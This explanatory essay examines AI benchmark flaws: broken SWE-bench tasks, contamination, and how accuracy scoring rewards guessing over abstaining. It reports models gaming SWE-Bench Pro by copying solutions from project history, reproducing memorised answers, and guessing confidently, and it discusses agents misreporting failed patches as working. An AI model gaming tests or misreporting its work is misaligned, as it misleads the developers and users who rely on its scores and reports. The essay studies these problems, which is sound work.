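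Replacing a benchmark restores useful information. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo looked nearly equal on MMLU, where they were about one point apart, but they were nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. Rewording the prompt also changed scores less on MMLU-Pro (about 2%) than on MMLU (4% to 5%).

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has most of these problems. Stanford HAI reports that performance on it rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, but these figures are percentages of a human baseline, not the share of tasks solved. The best model in the same chapter's SWE-bench chart solved 76.8% of the tasks.

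Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report and the project's code as it was at the time, and writes a change. Hidden tests check that the change works and hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI created the Verified version in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was because of the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

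In 49 of the faulty problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test imported a function by a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a working solution with a different function name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't requested in the bug report. The remaining seven had other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The faults could therefore explain much of the slowdown, and flat scores at this level don't show that models had stopped improving at software work.

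The faulty problems also provided evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One problem's tests required a new setting that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If the model solved all 31 problems from memory, this would have added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. But some of the successes may have been good guesses, and memory could also have helped on sound problems.

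OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, gave the exact change and line numbers for one problem. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so it could have leaked them in its questions. OpenAI had another model check the worst cases for leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand. It published examples but not the share of problems affected, so the audit is good evidence that contamination occurred but doesn't show how many points it added to the models' scores.

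OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* suggested that a contaminated test could make rivals, especially open models, look better. But OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had created and published evidence against its own model. Wang and colleagues also independently flagged the two problems that OpenAI used as its main examples of faulty tests.

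### The same problems in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It is harder and broader, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's public dashboard would also switch to it, for a "clearer signal" of advanced coding ability.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Claude did at least some of the analysis. The most common fault was overly lenient tests. For example, one task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. A different task had tests from a version of the software with a known bug, so a correct solution would fail them.

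In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reached a similar conclusion. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI reviewed the tasks, using an automatic filter that flagged 286 for closer inspection. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced engineers, working separately, judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and stopped recommending the benchmark.

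The rise of 57 points is hard to interpret. It was fast partly because of where it started, since scores move fastest in the middle of the range. Even when corrected for this with the Epoch index's formula, assuming equal slopes, SWE-Bench Pro scores rose more than five times as fast per month as SWE-bench Verified scores had in the six months before February. Faulty problems held down scores on the older test, which probably explains much of the remaining difference. Better harnesses and training aimed at the new test could explain some of it.

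The 80.3% score also looks too high. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Most of the other broken tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, have faults that should make a correct solution fail, so a model that solved everything else would score about 75%. Either some of the tasks in that 25% were solvable after all, or models passed them using information they weren't supposed to have.

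There is evidence for the second explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding-agent index in June, after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's history of changes. Contamination seems to be a smaller problem. In February, OpenAI tested for it and found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete solution.

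The June change also shows how much the choice of tests can affect a composite index. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. After the switch, its index score rose from 65 to 76 and it moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the switch, but a reader comparing the May and July rankings could have mistaken the 11-point rise for an improvement in the model.

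### Errors in other benchmarks

The audits of these two benchmarks produced very different estimates.

| Benchmark | Reviewer | Share of tasks with serious faults |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 5% to 10% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, with AI agents | 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, with engineers | 34.1% |

Epoch AI earlier described the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as relatively low, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Reviewers may disagree partly because they judge vague tasks by different standards. A task that leaves out a detail may be unfair if the model has to guess it, but reasonable if a good programmer would find it in the surrounding code.

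Wang and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to check 168 benchmarks, containing 34,285 tasks, against a single standard. The agent inspected each task's instructions, environment and grading, and rated any problem as minor or, if it made the task impossible to solve as written, major. It found at least one major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest for maths (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest for safety (42.2%), medicine (41.5%) and professional work (38.4%). Developers' headline tests have shifted from exam questions to professional tasks, so they may now contain more errors.

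The agent also makes mistakes. The researchers had it audit Terminal-Bench 2 using an earlier Claude model, then compared its findings with 21 issues that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently. The agent found two-thirds of those issues, and 58% of its findings matched one. The 58% is a lower bound on the share of findings that were correct, because the maintainers hadn't fixed everything. If both rates held for all 168 benchmarks, false alarms and missed faults would nearly cancel out, and about 22% of tasks would be faulty. This estimate is weak because it relies on one benchmark, but it suggests that the headline figure is at least plausible.

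Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. The researchers treat this as evidence that faulty tasks distort results. That is partly right, but the agent may also be more likely to flag long and complicated tasks, and removing difficult tasks would raise scores even if nothing were wrong with them.

Another widely quoted figure, Stanford HAI's error rate of up to 42% on popular benchmarks, seems to be a misreading. The 42% is for GSM8K, and the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that reviewers confirmed as invalid. On that reading, reviewers confirmed 21 of the 50 as invalid, on a test with more than a thousand questions. GSM8K may contain other invalid questions, but the chart doesn't show that they make up 42% of the test.

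FutureHouse estimates that the literature contradicts about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Biology and medicine make up 11% of the questions, so if 29% of those answers were wrong, a perfect model would lose about 3 points on them, plus some more for chemistry. An error of this size mattered little in 2025, when the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3%, which may help explain why developers kept using the test. It will matter more as scores approach the maximum and a few points decide the ranking.

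Wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key usually lower scores, so they can't explain a large rise unless the model has learned those answers. An unusually high score on questions with known errors would be a useful sign of contamination.

### Evidence that models have improved

Results on new questions provide the clearest evidence against contamination. The International Mathematical Olympiad uses new problems every year. Stanford HAI reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points in 2025, enough for a gold medal, within the contest's time limit. The 2024 result was 28 points. The system couldn't have memorised the answers, and nobody chose the problems to suit it. Training aimed at olympiad maths could still explain part of the gain, and a developer whose model had done badly might not have announced the score.

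ARC-AGI-3 also came out in 2026. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best model scored about 0.5% at the test's release in March. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. The foundation scores models on environments it hasn't made public, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gain. But developers knew about the test and could practise on similar puzzles, which makes the size of the gain weaker evidence of how well the models would handle a kind of task nobody had prepared them for.

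Epoch AI's index tracks progress across many benchmarks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of 125.8 and o1 (December 2024) 142.3. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. The increase from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is close to that pace.

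Dropping a saturated test or adding a hard one shouldn't change this trend much, because the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty. One contaminated benchmark out of 41 can't produce such a trend. But the index would also rise if developers trained for most of the popular tests, or if harnesses improved across the benchmarks. Its steady growth is strong evidence that something general has changed, but weaker evidence that the change extends to work unlike the benchmarks.

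The most useful check on this is to have people judge the work by their own standards. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems and decided whether they would accept each one, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency.

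Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the benchmark's. Some of the rejected solutions were badly written, and others didn't fix the problem or broke something else. So SWE-bench Verified seems to have been too strict on some problems, as OpenAI found, and too lenient on many others.

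The effect on progress is less clear. Scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly under the maintainers' standard, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR considers this weak evidence of slower progress. Maintainers did accept many more solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's code to be better than Claude Opus 4's. The study covers a single benchmark and ends with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it can't show whether the gap has changed since.

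A benchmark score can also understate what a model can do, because most evaluations count one attempt by one model. A user can try several times, or ask several models, and keep the best result. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem and each attempt is independent, it has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again. The user also needs a way to recognise the correct answer, which is easier for a program that either runs or crashes than for a legal argument.

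This argument is more about how capable models are than how much they have improved. If extra attempts would have helped older models as much as newer ones, the older models' scores were also too low, and the gap between old and new scores stays about the same.

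## Why accuracy scoring favours guessing

A benchmark's scoring rule can affect a model's behaviour as well as its apparent progress. The main concern is hallucination, in which a language model presents a plausible falsehood as fact. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's first suggestion was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's answer was an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for more context.

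Kalai and colleagues, whose list of ten influential benchmarks came up earlier, argue that common scoring rules encourage this behaviour. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* with new experiments. It has five premises, which the paper doesn't number:

1. Developers and their audiences pay most attention to a few evaluations.
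2. Most of these evaluations use binary grading, so "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer.
3. Under binary grading, abstaining never scores better than guessing.
4. Developers optimise their models for these evaluations.
5. Models that guess on evaluations also guess when people use them.

The conclusion that models guess when they should abstain also assumes that a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. OpenAI ranks the outcomes this way in its published rules for its models, but the size of the harm varies. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A programmer who can test code in seconds may even prefer a guess to no answer.

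If nearly all benchmarks use binary grading, a developer has the same reason to favour guessing whether it reports the same tests as its rivals or picks its own. Concentration on a few benchmarks better explains why specialised hallucination tests haven't solved the problem, since a good result on a test that few people look at can't make up for a lower score on one that everyone reports.

### Why abstaining never wins

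Kalai and colleagues call the third premise Observation 1 and prove it in a few lines. They consider one question with binary grading and a finite number of plausible responses. The model assigns each response a probability of being correct.

1. At least one response other than an abstention would earn the point.
2. The probabilities of the responses being correct therefore add up to at least 1. They can add up to more if the grader would accept several different wordings.
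3. A finite list of numbers that adds up to at least 1 can't consist entirely of zeros, so at least one response has a probability above zero.
4. A response with probability p of being correct has an expected score of 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.
5. The best guess therefore has an expected score above zero. An abstention always scores zero, so the best guess beats it.

Accuracy scoring favours guessing over not answering, however unsure the model is. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it is worth about 0.003 points on average. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses would get about three right and 997 wrong, but its accuracy score would reflect only the three right answers. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

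The proof assumes that abstaining is never the right answer, which isn't true of every test. In BBQ, the test of social bias, the correct option for many questions is that nobody can tell who did something, so a model earns the point by declining to name anyone.

Observation 1 is also about whether a model answers, not how confidently it answers. On GPQA Diamond, a model could write that it is only 30% sure, then choose option C in the required format, and still get full credit if C was correct. Kalai and colleagues' claim that binary evaluations give no credit to answers that appropriately express uncertainty is therefore too strong for tests like this. Binary grading penalises a model for withholding an answer, but often ignores any doubts expressed with one. It therefore gives developers more reason to make models answer everything than to make them sound certain.

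The incentive to guess can be stronger when a language model does the grading, because such graders sometimes accept wrong answers. If a grader accepted every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, a guess with a 10% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.145 instead of 0.10. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers even in maths.

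### Two models on 100 questions

Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A abstains on the other 40. Model B guesses on them and gets 4 right. If the questions have four options each and B picks at random, it will get 10 right on average.

| Model and format | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, either format | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |
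| B, open questions | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% |
| B, four options | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |

B scores higher than A in both formats, although it has no more knowledge than A and makes at least 30 errors, while A makes none. B's lead is more than twice as large in the multiple-choice format. On the open questions, B would also outscore a third model that could answer 62 without guessing and abstained on the rest, so a developer choosing between those two by accuracy would reject the model with more knowledge.

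The gain from guessing is the share of questions a model doesn't know, multiplied by the chance that a guess is right. This gain shrinks as models improve. A model that knows 92% of the answers on a four-option test gains only 2 points by guessing the rest. But the ten best models on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard were only 2.3 points apart, so a 2-point gain could still move a model from near the bottom of that group to near the top. When developers replace a saturated test with a much harder one, models know fewer of the answers and can again gain more by guessing, unless guesses on the new test are much less likely to be right.

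Kalai and colleagues found a similar pattern in two real models from OpenAI. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, although it made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered, compared with 21% for o4-mini. Its accuracy was lower because it abstained more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than o4-mini, which got 20.2%.

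The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, close to model B's success rate on the open questions. For someone who can't check the answers, those extra guesses would do more harm than good.

### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To test the second premise, Kalai and colleagues checked how each of their ten benchmarks treats an abstention.

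| Grading method | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Match with a reference answer, judged by a language model | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Multiple choice, or a match judged by a language model | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Checks on whether a response follows instructions | IFEval | None |
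| Software tests | SWE-bench | None |
| Score from 1 to 10, given by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

WildBench is the only one that might give an abstention any credit. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" would probably score in the lower range, below an answer that contains made-up facts. This is a reading of the rubric, since Kalai and colleagues didn't submit abstentions for scoring. A grader might also put a completely fabricated answer in the lower range.

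The count of nine out of ten is accurate, but two of the nine are weak examples. IFEval contains tasks such as writing a summary of more than 300 words without commas. "I don't know" is rarely a sensible response to such a task, so the test hardly penalises admitting uncertainty. SWE-bench's coding tasks also have no natural "I don't know". The closest equivalent is to stop and report that the bug remains unfixed, which earns zero, the same as a patch that doesn't work. The other seven support the premise directly, because "I don't know" is a natural response to their questions.

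The ten benchmarks came from four influential leaderboards. That sample suits an argument about which benchmarks get attention, but it doesn't show how benchmarks in general score abstention. HELM alone has hundreds of evaluations, and some of them accept "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues disclose that three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI. The company would benefit if evaluators gave more credit for abstaining, since GPT-5-mini abstains far more than o4-mini. That is a reason to check the audit, which is easy because the grading rules are public.

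The result seems to hold for the tests that developers reported most in 2025. The audit covers six of the top 15, if GPQA Diamond counts as GPQA and SWE-bench Verified as SWE-bench. Most of the others are maths contests, multiple-choice tests or programming problems, where declining to answer scores zero.

SimpleQA is an exception, because its grader records "not attempted" separately from "incorrect". Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy is often the headline figure anyway, contrary to its designers' intentions, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Because developers choose which figure to publish, a benchmark can record abstentions separately while the headline figure treats them the same as wrong answers.

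### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration error. If a model claims 90% confidence in every answer but gets only 20% right, its calibration error is 70%. Most models had calibration errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues checked in mid-2025.

Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to argue that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that answers every question incorrectly, with 0% confidence each time, has a calibration error of zero. A model that answers every question correctly, also with 0% confidence, never hallucinates but has a calibration error of 100%.

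Kalai and colleagues are right that the two measures differ, but their first case is less convincing than their second. They describe hallucinations as confident falsehoods, and an answer given with 0% confidence hardly fits that description. They reply that many users ignore such warnings, so it may be better to withhold the answer. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but a careful user could still learn a lot from well-calibrated confidence figures, including which answers to discard.

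Humanity's Last Exam uses accuracy as its primary measure and calibration error as a secondary one. This ranking matters more for the second premise, because a model that guesses can raise its headline score even if its calibration error shows that its confidence is unreliable.

### Newer tests and agents

The audit's 2026 version uses the same ten benchmarks as the 2025 version, so it doesn't cover the shift towards tests of agents. Of the 12 frontier benchmarks that Wang and colleagues listed in spring 2026, only SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam closely resemble anything in the audit.

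The newer tests mostly appear to give the same incentive. On ten of the 12, graders check a final answer or the result of a task, such as whether software passes its tests or a database ends up in the right state. An agent that stops and reports that it is stuck gets no credit on most of these tasks. OSWorld is a partial exception, because some of its tasks are impossible and an agent earns the point on those by reporting that it can't do them. On GDPval, graders compare the model's work with a professional's rather than marking it right or wrong, but a model that submitted nothing would presumably lose.

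AA-Omniscience, part of the Artificial Analysis index, is a clearer exception. Artificial Analysis designed it to penalise wrong answers, so a model can do better by abstaining. In late 2026, most of the tests that developers report still seem to favour guessing.

Agents can also ask for missing details instead of guessing, which most exam questions don't allow. OpenAI faulted some SWE-bench Verified problems for testing details they don't state. A programmer at work could ask the project's maintainers what they wanted, but a model taking the benchmark has nobody to ask, so it must guess to have any chance of passing.

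A failed patch isn't necessarily a hallucination, but it becomes misleading if the agent claims that it works. Software tests can't detect a false claim because they check the code, not the message that comes with it. An agent that submits its best attempt with an honest warning scores the same as one that falsely reports success. Binary grading therefore gives coding agents a reason to submit something, but no direct reason to misreport whether it works.

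### Errors that start in pretraining

Benchmarks can't be the only cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that models would produce errors after pretraining even if every statement in the training text were true. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text.

Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a judge sees a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and has to sort them. A language model can act as the judge by calling a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above a certain cut-off. Kalai and colleagues show that:

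error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of possible errors. For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model's output lands above the cut-off and how often real text does. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

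If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the judge can't tell the right date from a wrong one and will be wrong about half the time. Doubling that error rate gives about 1, so a model that always gives a date will be wrong almost every time. Spelling is different because it follows patterns that a model can learn from other words.

The best-known result from this argument is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. The number of facts seen once is a way to estimate how many facts the model has never seen, so the result doesn't mean that the model gets those particular birthdays wrong.

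The estimate comes from a method associated with Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, many facts that appear only once in a sample of text suggest that many more are missing from it. A model that has learned from the text to answer questions about such facts will also make up answers about the missing ones.

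The full result, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts some correction terms:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. With 20% of birthdays seen once and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for 100 million examples but about 8% for one million. "At least 20%" is therefore a good approximation only for very large datasets. The theorem also assumes that facts are random and unrelated, which is more realistic for birthdays than for most knowledge.

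One-off facts don't explain every error. Models also invent books and articles, even though real titles tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. Models can also miscount letters. Asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly found one. False statements in the training data cause errors too.

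Despite these results, a finished product can avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that uses a calculator and a database of answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for most questions. Later stages of training can also teach a language model to abstain.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* to prove that hallucination is inevitable. This seems to contradict Kalai and colleagues, but one of the proofs is compatible with a model that avoids false statements by abstaining. That proof takes any list of models that a computer could generate and constructs a set of correct answers so that each model gets at least one wrong. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could refuse to answer an unsolvable problem, but treat this as a failure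 of completeness. They agree with Kalai and colleagues about the incentive, since they list binary grading as one of four sources of hallucination.

### From test scores to habits

The first three premises show, at most, that a developer could raise its scores by making a model guess. The last two are about what developers and models actually do, so they need empirical evidence.

Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. A team that trains several versions of a model and keeps the most accurate will tend to keep versions that guess, even if nobody on the team wants a model that makes things up. But developers also care about other things, such as whether customers trust their products. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstains more than o4-mini, even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA,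 a well-known test. GPT-5-mini may have done better on other tests, which would have made that choice easier.

One objection to the fifth premise is that a model could guess in exams and abstain elsewhere, as many students do. This is possible, since telling GPT-5-mini to guess cut its abstentions from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%. A model might learn to treat four lettered options and a required answer format as signs of an exam, and behave differently when a user asks an ordinary question.

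A model would find it harder to learn to separate test questions from ordinary ones on a test like SimpleQA. Its questions look much like ones a user might type, and the standard prompt doesn't mention the scoring. A model trained to always answer them would have few cues for when to stop guessing. Guessing habits should therefore carry over to ordinary use more easily from short factual questions than from multiple-choice exams, even though random guesses are more often right on the exams.

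Instructions to abstain don't always work. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. This is only an anecdote from one question to one model, and the errors could have come from pretraining rather than any benchmark. Researchers would have to compare how often models guess before and after developers train them for accuracy to separate the two causes.

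## Whether reported benchmarks have made models guess more

Developers have an incentive to make models guess, but that doesn't prove they have acted on it. Arguments about benchmarks and hallucination often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that training with right-or-wrong rewards harms calibration, that current models guess too much, and that the benchmarks developers report are the cause. Researchers can test the first claim by training models and the second by asking models questions. The third is harder to test because it depends on why developers made their choices, which outsiders can rarely observe.

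### A reward that depends on confidence

Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same rule as binary grading. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared it with a reward that also depends on how confident the model claims to be. Each response contains an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

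reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on grading weather forecasts. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, its reward depends on the confidence it states.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

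The model gets the highest average reward when the confidence it states matches its true chance of being right. Under the usual reward, the same answer would average 0.30 whatever confidence the model stated, so training would not encourage it to state its confidence accurately.

Damani and colleagues prove that penalizing poor calibration doesn't give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, even though a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. Such an answer gets a reward of zero. If the model instead states its true probability p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never below zero and rises with p. The model therefore does best by always giving the answer most likely to be right.

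This also means the reward doesn't train a model to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right still scores 0.01 on average, compared with 0 for "I don't know", though this advantage is a tenth of what it is under binary grading. The model learns to attach a warning to a doubtful answer, and the user or another program has to decide what to do with the answer.

Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, with each reward. Some copies trained on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Other copies trained on 15,000 maths problems from the Big-Math collection.

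The researchers then tested the models on questions like those used in training and on five or six unfamiliar datasets, including SimpleQA and GPQA. To measure calibration error, on a scale from 0 to 1, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy, familiar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar datasets | Calibration error |
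|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | None (original model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Big-Math | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Big-Math | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

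The Brier penalty greatly reduced calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point on familiar questions. It also made confidence more informative. Given one right and one wrong answer to HotpotQA questions, the model trained with the penalty gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, no better than chance, for the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. On unfamiliar datasets, however, even the confidence of the model trained with the penalty was off by more than 20 points.

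### How much harm right-or-wrong rewards do

These results are strong evidence that a better reward improves calibration, but weaker evidence that the usual reward makes it worse. Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. However, after training with right-or-wrong rewards, their models' calibration error fell on familiar questions and rose only on unfamiliar datasets, by 0.06 and 0.04. When they repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, the error never rose by more than 0.02.

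Part of the fall in calibration error on familiar questions comes from higher accuracy, which can hide a rise in confidence. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error. By that estimate, average confidence on HotpotQA was about 93% for the original Qwen2.5 model and almost 100% for the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. The same calculation gives increases of 3 to 4 points for the other two models. The training therefore raised the models' confidence, but they were already very overconfident.

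The way the researchers asked for confidence may explain some of the remaining harm. They prompted the original model to consider its confidence, but asked the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards for a number only after it had answered. When they prompted the trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the original model's 0.40. This suggests that right-or-wrong rewards mostly leave existing overconfidence in place.

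Some of the other studies that Damani and colleagues cite found that well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, while others found that reasoning models could judge their confidence better by thinking for longer.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, provide an independent replication. They trained three small models, from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, with a range of rewards. Right-or-wrong rewards produced the most overconfidence, and the Brier reward that Damani and colleagues proposed produced much better calibration. The one exception to this pattern was Qwen 3 on a set of difficult maths problems, where many responses were in an invalid format. For Qwen 2.5, the Brier reward lowered accuracy by at most about two points.

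This makes the advantage of the Brier reward more credible, but it mainly compares one reward with another, so it doesn't settle how much right-or-wrong rewards worsen a model's original calibration. The models in both studies had at most eight billion parameters, and frontier models may behave differently.

Tan and colleagues also tested a stronger penalty by doubling the Brier term, which gives a model more reward on average for giving up whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. On the modified HotpotQA questions, Qwen 2.5's accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under right-or-wrong rewards. On the difficult maths problems, its accuracy fell to almost zero, although the same model could get between 39% and 53% right. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer that penalises overconfidence too heavily could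 therefore train a model to give up on questions it could have answered.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Calibration experiments usually require an answer, so they can't show whether training makes models less willing to abstain. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested this with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have false premises or no known answer. Others leave out necessary information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. The researchers made some of the maths and science questions by deleting the context from problems in GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU. They mainly measured how often a model abstained when it should have.

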